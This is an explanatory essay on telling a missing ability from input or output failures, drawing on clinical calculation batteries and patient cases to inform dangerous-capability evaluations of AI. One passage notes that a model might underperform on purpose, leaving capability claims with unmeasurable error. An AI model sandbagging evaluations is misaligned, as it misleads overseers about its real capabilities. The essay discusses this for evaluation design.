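# Telling a missing ability from an input or output failure in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI, with lessons from neuropsychological test batteries

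## Why a failed test does not prove a missing ability

Three people look at a card with the sum 27 + 48 printed on it, and none answers 75, so an examiner who marks only the answers gives all three a zero. One has lost the ability to add. Another can add but can no longer read digits. The third reads the sum and adds correctly but cannot say or write the result.

Clinical neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thinking and behaviour, have worked for more than a century on telling patients who have lost an ability from those who cannot take in the problem or express the answer. They do this largely by varying how patients receive a problem and how they may answer it. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar task when they test systems for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. A system can fail such a test because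 it lacks the ability, because it received the problem in a form it could not use, or because the marking software rejected the form of a correct answer. An evaluator who mistakes a formatting fault for a missing ability may let a dangerous system into use without safeguards.

### One item, three stages

A test item must reach the person or AI system through an input channel, such as print, speech, an image or a text prompt. The central ability, which is the ability under test (here addition), must then produce a result. The person or system must give the answer through an output channel, such as speech, writing or pointing or, for an AI system, a string in a fixed format or a command to another program (a tool call). A channel deficit is a failure in either channel that lowers the score while the central ability is intact.

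Some general conditions also affect every stage at once. *A synoptic review of the concepts on acquired acalculia* (von Gunten and Wertheimer, 2000) lists attention, motivation and volition among the things calculation depends on, along with perception, language and fine movement. A patient who is exhausted or unwilling will do badly however the examiner puts the question.

With general conditions held fixed, a simple model of the score is

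P(correct) = i × c × o

where i is the probability that the item gets in intact, c the probability that the central ability then yields the right result, and o the probability that this result gets out intact. The model assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently. Take a patient with poor sight, for whom i = 0.6, c = 0.95 and o = 0.9. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.51, roughly half marks for someone whose arithmetic is right 95 times in 100. If the examiner reads the sums aloud and i rises to 0.98, the score becomes 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.84. The patient's arithmetic is exactly what it was.

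Now compare that patient with two others.

| Patient | i | c | o | Score | Score with i = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads poorly | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Calculates poorly | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Answers poorly | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

A score of 0.51 is consistent with every row of the table and with infinitely many other combinations, because one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Improving the input identifies the poor reader but does not distinguish the poor calculator from the poor answerer. To separate those two, the examiner would also have to change the form of the answer. AI researchers have begun to use the same approach. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing models that handle both images and text, in which the evaluator supplies the correct results of the earlier steps and then re-examines the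 step of interest. A large rise in the score points to a problem in the earlier steps, while a score that stays low suggests a deficit in the step itself.

What a single score does supply is a floor. No factor can exceed 1, so c must be at least as large as the score, 0.51 in this case. There is no matching ceiling: even a score of zero is compatible with perfect arithmetic if i or o is zero. That is the formal reason why failure is weaker evidence about an ability than success. (Guessing spoils the floor, of course. On a four-choice test a person with no ability at all scores about 0.25.)

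More detailed scoring does not always show whether a failed test reflects a missing ability. *Identifiability of the Multinomial Processing Tree-IRT model for the Philadelphia Naming Test* (2023) examines a model of picture naming in people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The model splits naming into several stages and uses the kinds of errors patients make as well as the number of right answers. Even so, different sets of probabilities for these stages can predict identical results.

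The simple model is most likely to go wrong in assuming independence. Suppose the patient with poor sight can make out only short sums, which are also the easy ones, and solves 95% of them. Reading the sums aloud adds the longer ones, of which the patient solves half. The score then rises to (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.68, well short of 0.84, because changing the input has also given the central ability harder sums to solve. Channels and ability can also be weak together. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) notes that extra task demands hurt young children more than older ones, and finds a similar pattern in smaller language models. The probabilities also need not multiply. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that psychometricians call a multiplying model non-compensatory because strength in one skill cannot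 make up for weakness in another, whereas in a compensatory model the skills add up, so it can. A language model that knows a subject well may compensate in this way by reconstructing a garbled word in a question from the words around it.

### Primary and secondary acalculia

Neurologists faced this problem with acalculia, the loss of calculation ability after brain damage, which they at first took for a by-product of aphasia. In 1908 Lewandowsky and Stadelmann published the first detailed report of a patient with a calculation disorder. Ardila and Rosselli (2002), in *Acalculia and Dyscalculia*, regard the report as a landmark because it separated such disorders from disorders of language. According to von Gunten and Wertheimer, the two physicians blamed an "optical" component of calculating, rather than poor intelligence or aphasia, because the patient could no longer picture written digits.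 In later terms, the case that separated calculation from language therefore looks rather like a visual failure that impaired calculation.

Salomon Henschen coined the word acalculia. Ardila and Rosselli date it to 1925 and von Gunten and Wertheimer to 1920, though Henschen had already published a paper on the brain's mechanisms for speech, music and calculation, *Über sprach-, musik- und rechenmechanismen und ihre lokalisationen im großhirn*, in 1919. He reviewed 305 published cases and 67 of his own, and identified patients who had trouble calculating but no evident trouble with language. He proposed that the brain areas for arithmetic were close to those for language and music but distinct from them.

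In 1926, Hans Berger drew the distinction between primary and secondary acalculia that clinicians still use. In primary acalculia, the patient has lost numerical concepts and cannot understand or carry out basic operations, so c itself has fallen. In secondary acalculia, another deficit, such as one of memory or language, causes the failure. Berger classed 3 of 18 patients as primary because he could not attribute their trouble with calculation to another deficit. Because this method works by elimination, the number of cases classed as primary depends on how many other explanations the examiner thinks to check.

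Some researchers have doubted that any case of acalculia would still look pure after a thorough enough search for other causes. Hécaen and colleagues, whose classification of the acalculias became standard, found no pure case among 183 patients. Ardila and colleagues gave a long battery of tests to 300 healthy male students and found five underlying factors in 41 scores. None was a factor for calculation, and mental arithmetic correlated with 25 of the 41 scores. This is evidence against arithmetic being a separate ability in healthy people, but it is weaker evidence about brain damage, since two abilities can rise and fall together across a population and still depend on different tissue. Studies of patients provide better evidence on that question. *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances* (Ardila and Rosselli, 2019) describes a group of 98 people with damage to the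 left side of the brain, of whom 19 had aphasia without acalculia and 6 had acalculia without aphasia. Those 6 cases show that aphasia does not cause all acalculia, but other secondary causes remain possible.

The same authors now recognise one primary form of acalculia and five secondary ones. Three of the secondary forms follow from aphasia, loss of reading and loss of writing, so they fit the model's channels fairly well. A fourth follows from poor planning and attention, which are general conditions. The fifth is spatial. A patient who ignores the left side of the page misses digits when reading and misplaces columns when writing. The type of acalculia affects treatment. A patient with the primary form has to relearn what numbers are, while one who neglects the left side of space may need little more than a thick coloured line down the left margin and practice in looking for it.

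Clinicians have also made the reverse mistake, taking a real loss of ability for an input or output failure. For decades they held that damage to the right side of the brain could disturb calculation only by causing spatial problems. *The brain lateralization and development of math functions* (Salillas, Benavides-Varela and Semenza, 2023) reviews later work in which patients who had right-sided damage but did not neglect one side of space failed at one-digit mental subtraction and multiplication, where there is no page to misread. In another study of right-sided damage, purely arithmetical errors outnumbered spatial ones. Many patients never have an examination that could tell a lost ability from an input or output failure, because the usual language assessments after a stroke seldom go beyond brief optional subtests of arithmetic (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025, *The role of the intraparietal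 sulcus in numeracy*).

### Competence and performance

The gap between an ability and a score falls under the more general distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. Chomsky (1965) defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, who has no memory limits, distractions or slips of the tongue.

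*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, using examples from infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall and lack only the motor control to act on that expectation. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but they may simply have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because the failure persisted when speech was not required, it became safer to conclude that the competence was missing.

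In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction between performance and competence for language models without mentioning knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They call the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence "auxiliary oversight", and they think researchers are much quicker to doubt a model's successes than its failures.

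A sceptic can fairly object that "ideal conditions" will excuse any failure, since some undiscovered constraint might always be to blame. Nim's case suggests that whoever claims a hidden competence should name the constraint, remove it, and show that performance improves. Deciding what counts as a constraint is harder. Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as auxiliary when it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Reading digits is clearly independent of adding them. Typing valid commands is much less clearly independent of the ability to break into a network, because an intruder needs valid commands to get in. For a safety test, the sensible answer depends on how easily somebody else could remove the obstacle.

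### What dangerous-capability evaluations are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. Its results can inform decisions about whether to release the system, to whom, with which tools and behind what safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the practical value of such tests depends on whether they inform these decisions. A rule-out claim is a statement, based on an evaluation, that a system lacks a dangerous capability. If the system has the capability, the claim is a false negative. A false positive is the opposite error of concluding that a system has a dangerous capability that it lacks.

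After a false positive, a developer delays a release or pays for safeguards it did not need, and users go without a useful product for a while. These losses are real, but further testing can usually end them. After a false negative, the harm falls on people outside the company, and if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall them. Let K be the loss from treating a harmless system as dangerous, L the loss from treating a dangerous one as harmless, and p the probability, after the test, that the capability is present. Acting on a rule-out claim has the lower expected loss only if pL < (1 − p)K, that is, if p < K/(K + L). If L is 99 times K, a figure chosen only for illustration, p has to be below 1%. For a capability that could do only slight harm, L may be smaller than K, and avoiding false positives should then take priority.

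A failed test lowers p less than one might expect. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has some capability, and that a capable system would have the same values as the poor reader above. The capable system would fail 49% of attempts, and a system without the capability would fail all of them. One failure therefore lowers p from 50% to 33%. If the input were repaired so that i = 0.98, one failure would lower p to 14%.

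Repeating the test can help, since seven independent failures would take p below 1% even with the poor input. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording or a parsing fault may explain it, and looks for consistent failure across similar items. But a channel deficit can cause equally consistent failure. If the marking software rejects every answer, the system fails every item whether or not it has the capability, and p stays at 50%.

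Output errors are more likely to cause failure on long tasks. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the chance of success as (1 − ε)^N for a task with N steps that must all succeed, where each step fails independently with probability ε. An AI system that must issue twenty commands and formats each correctly 95% of the time will complete all twenty in only 36% of attempts, even if it always chooses the right command. A system that can notice an error and try again will do better.

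Input and output failures may also disappear after the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a system that is harmless under restricted access may present different risks once somebody connects it to more powerful tools. An outsider can also fix such a failure by rewriting the prompt or the surrounding software, without adding to the system's underlying ability.

Elicitation means prompting, equipping or training an AI system so that a test shows what it can do. Evaluators such as METR use it to try to remove obstacles to the system's performance before they conclude from a low score that its ability is low. METR calls easily fixed failures "spurious".

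Elicitation may not overcome a model's unwillingness to perform. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This definition separates capability from effort, so the evaluator has to make sure that the system is trying. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) states that if a model can underperform on purpose, every statement about its capability carries an error that nobody can measure. The safety argument that paper discusses therefore relies on controls that do not depend on measuring capability, such as physical safeguards and checks on the code that the system actually writes.

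## How calculation batteries vary the presentation and the answer

A patient may fail at sums because they can't take in the numbers, can't calculate, or can't give the answer, and clinicians can't tell which from a single score. They therefore use a battery, a set of short tests with much the same content, in which they present the numbers in different forms and the patient replies in different ways. Which tests the patient passes then matters as much as how many.

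In 1994, Gérard Deloche and colleagues published EC301, a battery of 31 subtests for adults with brain damage. It covers the three usual notations for numbers: digits (47), written words (forty-seven) and spoken words. *Performance of a Brazilian population in the EC 301 calculation and number processing battery* (De Luccia and Ortiz, 2009) sorts the subtests into 13 kinds of task. Some are mental or written arithmetic. Others need hardly any calculation, such as counting dots, naming the plus sign, pointing to the larger of two numbers or saying how many days there are in a week.

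Seven of the subtests assess transcoding, which means turning a number from one form into another. They cover every pairing of input and output forms except those that would be plain copying.

| The patient gets | and says it | and writes digits | and writes words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | Repetition | Dictation | Dictation |
| Digits | Reading aloud | – | Conversion on paper |
| Written words | Reading aloud | Conversion on paper | – |

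Deloche and colleagues chose numbers with comparable wording and structure for each subtest, so a difference in scores between two cells should come from the change of form, not from harder numbers. A patient who does badly across the whole top row probably has trouble taking in spoken numbers, and one who does badly down the whole "says it" column probably has trouble saying them. If only one cell is low, the trouble may lie in that particular conversion.

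Other subtests in EC301 come in pairs. In one pair, the patient points to the larger of two numbers, shown as digits in eight items and as written words in eight more, so that only the input changes. Pointing makes few demands on output, but a patient who guesses at random will get at least seven of eight right about 3.5% of the time. In another subtest, the patient copies two numbers into the proper columns for a written calculation without solving it. A patient who cannot do this will fail written sums even if their arithmetic is intact.

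Calculation itself is tested in fewer ways. Patients do mental arithmetic on problems they hear or read, but they cannot point to the exact answer to a sum in any of the tasks that De Luccia and Ortiz describe. The closest is an estimation task with four approximate answers to choose from. A patient who cannot reliably say or write numbers therefore has little chance to show that they can still add.

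The scoring also loses some information. A correct answer earns two points, but on a few tasks it earns only one if the patient needs to hear the item again. On those tasks, a patient who gets every item right after a repetition has the same total as one who gets half of them right on the first hearing and misses the rest. An examiner who wants to find the cause of a low score should record repetitions separately.

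### What healthy people score

A gap between two subtest scores means little unless we know how large it is in healthy people. Deloche and colleagues gave EC301 to 180 healthy adults from three education levels, three age groups and both genders. The 18 combinations average ten people each, so the comparison group for an older woman with little schooling, for example, is small. Education affected scores on some tasks, and gender occasionally did.

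In *Assessment of calculation and number processing using the EC301 battery*, Dellatolas, Deloche and colleagues (2001) extended the norms to 551 adults in France, Belgium, Italy and Germany. Scores differed between countries on 16 of the 31 tasks. De Luccia and Ortiz then tested 44 healthy Brazilians. Their average scores ranged from 70.5% on the hardest subtest to 99.6% on the easiest, well below the European figures, and De Luccia and Ortiz suggest schooling and language as reasons. The French for 83 is literally "four twenties three", and a German says 93 as "three and ninety", so writing down a dictated number is a somewhat different task in each language.

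Schooling is particularly important when interpreting differences in performance between formats. De Luccia and Ortiz associate education with performance on transcoding tasks that need a written answer and on comparing numbers written as words. A patient who left school early and now does better with digits than with number words may always have done so. Without norms for people of similar schooling, an examiner could easily mistake this for a reading deficit caused by a stroke.

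### A shorter battery

De Luccia and Ortiz needed one or two sessions of about an hour each to administer EC301. The dCALQ, a French-language screening test for acquired number deficits, takes only 20 to 30 minutes. Macoir, Lavoie and Laforce (2026), in *Beyond language*, say it has 20 subtests, but their table lists 17. The maximum score is 123 points: 64 for recognising and understanding numbers, 30 for producing them and 29 for calculation.

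The shorter test keeps much of the design. Patients identify written digits, written number words and spoken number words. They also do four of the six conversions in the transcoding grid, but not the two between spoken and written number words. The calculation tasks are all mental arithmetic, so the test leaves out the visual and spatial side of written sums, as Macoir and colleagues acknowledge.

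A patient doing mental arithmetic has to hold the problem in mind while solving it, so a wrong answer may reflect a memory failure rather than an inability to calculate. The dCALQ's recognition subtests can show that a patient understands a spoken "eight", but not that they can keep two such numbers in memory and work on them. Among 14 people with a form of dementia that begins with language problems, those who could repeat longer strings of digits backwards also tended to calculate better (a rank correlation of 0.64). The dCALQ has only five items for each operation, each worth 20 percentage points, so it is better suited to detecting a problem than to identifying its cause.

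### A model of the parts

Inferring a cause from a pattern of scores requires a theory of which mental processes each task uses. *Cognitive Mechanisms in Number Processing and Calculation* (McCloskey, Caramazza and Basili, 1985) proposed one that has shaped much of the later work. It separates a number-processing system, used to understand and produce numbers, from a calculation system. Comprehension turns a number in any notation into an internal representation of its quantity. Calculation works on that representation, and production turns the result into digits or words.

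Number comprehension and production each have separate mechanisms for digits and for number words. Both also process the elements of a number separately from its structure, and errors can show which process has failed. A patient who hears "three hundred and fifty-two" and writes 358 has the right structure but a wrong digit. One who writes 30052 has the right digits but has lost the rule for combining them. The calculation system has separate parts for recognizing signs such as + and ×, storing facts such as 6 × 7 = 42, and applying procedures such as carrying.

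If the model is right, damage to each part should produce a different pattern of scores on a set of tests. The table shows the predicted patterns for six tasks. All written numbers are in digits, and "low" means a score below that of comparable healthy people.

| Damaged part | Pick the larger number | Read a number aloud | Printed sum, say answer | Printed sum, pick answer | Spoken sum, say answer | Spoken sum, write answer |
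|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding digits | Low | Low | Low | Low | Normal | Normal |
| Understanding spoken numbers | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Low | Low |
| Saying numbers | Normal | Low | Low | Normal | Low | Normal |
| Writing digits | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Low |
| Recognising written signs | Normal | Normal | Low | Low | Normal | Normal |
| Facts or procedures | Normal | Normal | Low | Low | Low | Low |

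The six rows all differ, so the pattern of scores should show which part is damaged if only one is. Damage to facts or procedures is the only single fault that lowers all four kinds of sum and spares the two simpler tasks. But two faults together can produce the same pattern. A patient who could neither recognise written signs nor understand spoken numbers would fail printed sums because of the signs and spoken sums because of the numbers, so their scores would match the bottom row exactly even though their arithmetic was intact. Two more tests, naming the signs and writing numbers to dictation, would reveal both faults. But the examiner would have to think of that combination first, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

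A patient's errors can help distinguish lost knowledge from an output failure without extra tests. McCloskey and colleagues imagine a patient who passes the tests of comprehension and production but answers 6 × 4 with 18 and 8 × 7 with 64. Both are correct answers to neighbouring problems. We wouldn't expect someone who retrieved the right product but had trouble saying it to give other products from the multiplication table so often. Only 42 of the numbers from 1 to 100 appear in the table for 1 to 10, so if errors were spread evenly over that range, at most about 42% would be numbers from the table. For one patient who had lost multiplication facts, 97 of 106 errors were numbers from the table.

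Identifying the failed stage does not show that the damage is limited to numbers. McCloskey and colleagues point out that a patient may fail to retrieve multiplication facts because of a fault that also affects other kinds of stored information. They also object that clinicians often diagnosed "spatial" acalculia whenever digits were in the wrong place, without saying which spatial mechanism had failed or what else the patient should then be unable to do. A patient who lines up the digits neatly but never shifts the second row of a long multiplication to the left has more likely lost a rule of the procedure than a sense of space.

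### When arithmetic depends on the format

The predictions in the table depend on the assumption that, once a number has been taken in, calculation proceeds in the same way whatever form the number came in. If that is wrong, changing the format changes the central ability being tested as well as the channel, so a gap between printed and spoken sums may not come from the channel alone.

In *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific*, Myers and Szücs (2015) describe two alternatives to the view that calculation relies on a common central representation of quantity. Campbell and Clark's encoding-complex model replaces it with a network of representations tied to particular notations, which can activate one another. Stanislas Dehaene's triple-code model lies between these two views. It has separate codes for digits, number words and approximate magnitude, and it stores multiplication facts in the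 word code.

Campbell and Clark based part of their case on McCloskey's own data. They reanalysed the mistakes of a patient who misread numbers aloud, apparently because he picked the wrong word to say. He was more likely to mistake one number for another when the two looked alike, were close in size, or were both odd or both even. If he had converted the digits to abstract quantities before choosing a word, their appearance should not have affected his mistakes.

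Studies of healthy people provide more direct evidence. In a study by Campbell, Parker and Doetzel, adults were slower and less accurate at arithmetic with number words than with digits. Slower reading might explain that difference, but they also reported working out the answer, rather than remembering it, more often with words than with digits. Myers and Szücs showed people a number from 1 to 9, removed it, and then showed a second number with a proposed sum to check. When the second number was a digit, people's response times depended on whether the first had been a digit or a word. This suggests that they had not simply stored the first number as an abstract quantity.

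There is also evidence that digits and number words share a common representation, since the time people take to compare two numbers varies with the distance between them in much the same way for both. Myers and Szücs reply that an experiment may fail to find a difference only because it was too small or too insensitive. That is fair, but a difference in response time is also weak evidence about a patient who gets half the answers wrong. In healthy adults, format effects are mostly differences in speed and small changes in accuracy. When a patient goes from near-perfect scores on spoken sums to near-zero on printed ones, a change of method can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

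A smaller gap between scores on sums in digits and sums in words can come entirely from calculation. Suppose a patient correctly reads 95% of sums in either form, solves 90% of those read in digits and 75% of those read in words, and correctly reports 95% of the answers. The scores are 81% and 68%. An examiner who assumes that calculation is equally accurate in both forms would wrongly attribute the gap to poor reading of words. Comparing the patient with healthy people helps, because only the part of the gap that exceeds theirs needs explaining.

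The triple-code model raises a harder problem for the idea of a channel deficit. If multiplication facts are stored as strings of words, then language is part of multiplication itself, and a patient who loses language has lost some arithmetic, not just a way of expressing it. The model ties subtraction more closely to magnitude. Laurent Cohen, Anna Wilson, Véronique Izard and Dehaene therefore recommended in 2008 that clinicians prioritize familiar multiplications and simple subtractions. A patient who fails only the multiplications is hard to classify as having either a central or a channel deficit.

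Myers and Szücs also criticise how McCloskey and colleagues measured comprehension. They argue that the tasks tested recognition, and that a patient might fail them because of trouble encoding what they see. This makes little difference when separating arithmetic from earlier steps, since encoding and comprehension both come before calculation. A patient who passes by using a shortcut is a bigger problem. *Ability of aphasic individuals to perform numerical processing and calculation tasks* mentions patients who, when asked for the larger of two written number words, often went by word length. A patient can correctly choose "seventeen" over "six" this way without any grasp of quantity.

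### Both forms at once, or each in turn

A statement that the examiner gave the problems in writing and read them aloud can describe two different procedures. In simultaneous presentation, the patient sees each problem while hearing it. In crossed presentation, the patient reads one set of problems and hears a matched set, and the examiner also varies the form of the answer.

Cohen, Wilson, Izard and Dehaene suggest simultaneous presentation for single-digit arithmetic, as a way to reduce the contribution of deficits outside calculation. The gain can be large. Suppose a patient takes in a printed problem with probability 0.6 and a spoken one with probability 0.7, and that the two succeed or fail independently. The problem is lost only if both fail, so the probability that it gets in is

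1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.7) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88.

If the patient then calculates correctly 95% of the time and manages to express 90% of the answers, the score is 75% with print and speech together, compared with 51% with print alone and 60% with speech alone.

The formula again assumes that the two channels fail independently, but long numbers or drifting attention can make both fail on the same problem. The figure stays at 0.7 if every problem that fails by ear also fails in print, and reaches 1 if no problem fails in both. It could fall below 0.7 if hearing and reading the problem together confuses the patient. The formula also assumes that a failed channel delivers nothing, but a patient who reads 6 as 9 while hearing "six" has two versions of the problem and must decide which to trust.

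Simultaneous presentation helps a patient who cannot get the answer out only if the examiner also lets them say it, write it or point to it. It also doesn't show where the fault is. A score of 0.75 could come from the patient just described, from one who cannot take in spoken numbers but reads 88% of written ones correctly, or from one who takes in everything but calculates correctly only 84% of the time. Simultaneous presentation does give a better lower bound on the ability, which is useful if the only question is whether the patient can calculate.

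To find the fault, the examiner has to separate what simultaneous presentation combines. Take a patient who takes in 60% of printed sums and 95% of spoken ones, calculates correctly 95% of the time, and gets out 90% of spoken answers but 70% of written ones. With crossed presentation the expected scores are:

| | Answer spoken | Answer written |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in print | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Sum read aloud | 0.81 | 0.63 |

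Moving from speech to print multiplies the score by 0.63 in both columns, and moving from a spoken to a written answer multiplies it by 0.78 in both rows. These are the ratios between the channels (0.60/0.95 and 0.70/0.90), because arithmetic ability affects every cell equally and cancels out. If the stages are independent, the products of the two diagonals must also be equal, apart from chance. Here 0.51 × 0.63 and 0.81 × 0.40 are both about 0.32. A large discrepancy would mean that input and output interfere with each other or that the format changes the calculation.

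What the crossed table cannot do is measure calculation when the channels are equally bad. A patient with good channels (0.95 each) who calculates correctly 55% of the time scores 0.50 in every cell. So does a patient who calculates correctly 95% of the time but takes in only 55% of problems in either form. Transcoding separates them. Reading a number aloud uses the same input and output as solving a printed sum and saying the answer, but needs no arithmetic. On the simple model,

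printed sum with spoken answer ÷ reading aloud = (i × c × o) ÷ (i × o) = c.

Dividing a score of 0.50 by the share of the material read correctly gives about 0.56 for the poor calculator, who reads 90% correctly, and about 0.96 for the patient with poor input, who reads 52% correctly. This is why a battery for acalculia should include tests without any arithmetic.

Dividing the calculation score by the reading score is accurate only to the extent that the two tasks require the same reading. A sum contains two numbers and a sign. If a patient reads each number correctly with probability 0.77, they read both correctly only about 60% of the time. Dividing by the score for reading single numbers would then give 0.74 for a patient whose true calculation accuracy is 0.95, making a reading deficit look like a calculation deficit. Having the patient read whole sums aloud gives a better match, but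 the triple-code model includes a direct route from digits to words that bypasses magnitude, so a patient may read "8 − 3" perfectly without grasping how much 8 is.

Crossed presentation also takes more work. Testing two input formats with two output formats requires four sets of matched items, because a patient who has already solved 27 + 48 in print may remember the answer on hearing it. The examiner should also vary the order of the sets, or fatigue will lower scores on whichever comes last. A sensible compromise is to start by presenting each problem in both input formats at once and letting the patient answer in either output format, then cross the formats only if the patient still fails or the cause of the failure matters for treatment.

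### Whether reading aloud changes the test

Reading a problem aloud often changes it slightly, although both procedures rest on the assumption that it does not. When an examiner says "forty-seven" while pointing to 47, the patient no longer has to work out that the 4 stands for four tens. When the examiner says "times" for ×, the patient no longer has to recognise the sign, which McCloskey and colleagues count as part of the calculation system itself. Reading aloud removes an obstacle to testing addition, but it also removes part of what a test of written arithmetic is meant to measure. A problem that is only spoken also adds a burden, because the patient has to remember the words.

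Many schools have faced the same question when letting pupils with disabilities have test questions read aloud. Critics worry that this makes the test easier for anybody. Researchers commonly judge such an accommodation by "differential boost", which means that it should help pupils who have the relevant deficit more than pupils who do not. A stricter version requires that pupils without the deficit gain nothing.

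The poor reader in the earlier examples gains 33 points from having the sums read aloud. A good reader with equally good arithmetic, for whom i rises from 0.95 to 0.98, gains about 3 points, so the accommodation passes easily.

The effect of reading a test aloud depends on the subject. Two meta-analyses of read-aloud studies were published in 2014, one by Heather Buzick and Elizabeth Stone and the other by Hongli Li. Buzick and Stone found that pupils with and without disabilities both gained on reading tests, those with disabilities more, while the average gains on mathematics tests were small for both groups. Li also found larger gains for pupils with disabilities, and larger effects in reading than in mathematics. The gains on reading tests among pupils without disabilities are a reason for caution, because reading aloud probably takes away some of the work that the test is meant to measure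 for them. The small gains in mathematics suggest that print was not the main obstacle for most of the pupils. It may still have been an obstacle for some, because "pupils with disabilities" is a much wider group than pupils who read badly. If a quarter of the group gained 12 points and the rest gained none, the average would be 3.

Li also found that human readers produced larger gains than recordings or computers. Perhaps people slow down for a struggling pupil or stress the important words. In a clinic, where the examiner usually knows the answer, a fixed recording would be safer for comparing formats, though it may help the patient less.

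Differential boost is limited evidence that an accommodation is valid, because it can appear even when the accommodation makes the calculation itself easier. If reading aloud also gives everyone a hint that raises the probability of a correct calculation from 0.7 to 0.8, the poor reader's score rises from 0.38 to 0.71 and the good reader's from 0.60 to 0.71. The poor reader still gains three times as much, so the accommodation passes the differential boost test. The good reader's gain reveals the problem, because better input accounts for only about 2 of the 11 points.

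That clue is lost when the comparison group already scores near full marks. The 28 healthy adults whom Macoir and colleagues tested averaged 28.89 out of 29 for calculation. If an examiner gave everyone the answers, the patients' scores would rise far more than the healthy adults', and giving the answers would meet the criterion for differential boost. The comparison group needs room to improve, either because its problems are harder or because its members score low for some other reason. Patients who read well but are poor at arithmetic are especially suitable. If reading the problems aloud raises their scores as much as poor readers' scores, it is helping with more than reading.

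## Patients who could calculate but failed calculation tests

In *Number processing in pure alexia*, Cohen and Dehaene (1995) describe two men who calculated much better when they heard the problems than when they read them. G.O.D., aged 71, had been a radio and television technician, and S.M.A., aged 77, a diplomat. A month before the tests, each had a stroke at the back of the left half of the brain that left him with pure alexia, a loss of reading in someone who can still speak and write. Both men wrote 30 dictated words without a spelling mistake, but when they saw the same words in print, G.O.D. could read one of them and S.M.A. two.

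They had much less trouble with single digits, but they still failed many simple printed sums. When Cohen and Dehaene showed them pairs of digits and asked for the total, G.O.D. got 14 of 20 wrong (70%) and S.M.A. got 25 of 40 wrong (62.5%). When the men heard the problems instead, G.O.D. made no mistakes in 40 and S.M.A. made two in 20. Spoken and printed sums need the same arithmetic and the same kind of answer, so the fault had to occur before the addition, in reading the digits.

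### The right answer to the wrong problem

Cohen and Dehaene then had the men read both digits aloud before adding them. When shown 2 and 4, G.O.D. said "four and six makes ten". Over 60 trials the two men gave 36 wrong totals, but in every trial except one the total was correct for the digits they had said.

This pattern locates the fault because reading aloud reveals a step that is normally hidden. A patient who reads correctly but adds badly might say "two and four makes seven", and so might one who adds correctly but then says the wrong number. Only a failure before the addition produces wrong digits followed by their correct total. Coincidence is unlikely, since two different digits from 1 to 9 can have 15 different totals, and a wrong answer picked at random would match the total of the misread digits only about one time in fifteen.

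Reading aloud might have disturbed the task, but the share of wrong totals stayed fairly close to what it had been, at 75% for G.O.D. and 52.5% for S.M.A. Misreading also accounts for roughly the number of errors each man had made when he did not read the printed sums aloud. G.O.D. misread 45% of the digits he was adding, so he should have read both digits of a pair correctly 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of the time, and he had got 30% of the sums right. S.M.A. misread 35%, which predicts 42% correct, and he had scored 37.5%.

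The men might have recognised the digits, said the wrong names, and then added the numbers they heard themselves say. They had no general trouble saying numbers. When an examiner spelled out "eight, four, zero", S.M.A. could turn it into "eight hundred forty", and he got 19 of 20 such items right. The men could still have had trouble getting from a written digit to its name, as Cohen and Dehaene propose. This explanation would not change the conclusion about whether the men could add, because that fault also comes before the addition.

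The same analysis works when a patient misreads the sign instead of the digits. McCloskey's *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing* (1992) describes two Portuguese patients, A.L. and M.A., whom Ferro and Botelho had studied. Given 721 + 36 in print, A.L. answered 25,956, which is 721 × 36. Such a match is very unlikely to be an accident, so one long problem can be stronger evidence than several short ones. Both patients did well when they heard the problems. On scores for printed and spoken problems alone, they would look much like G.O.D. Their errors distinguish them, because A.L. applied the wrong operation to the correct numbers, whereas G.O.D. misread the numbers and then calculated correctly.

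### A reading check that misses the fault

An examiner who suspected a reading problem would ask the patient to name some digits. G.O.D. would have nearly passed that test. Cohen and Dehaene used the same printed digit pairs in four tasks and counted how many digits the men misread in each.

| What the patient did with the pair | Digits G.O.D. misread | Digits S.M.A. misread |
|---|---|---|
| Named each digit ("two, four") | 7.5% | 17.5% |
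| Read the pair as one number ("twenty-four") | 45% | 52.5% |
| Read the digits, then picked the larger | 10% | 15% |
| Read the digits, then added them | 45% | 35% |

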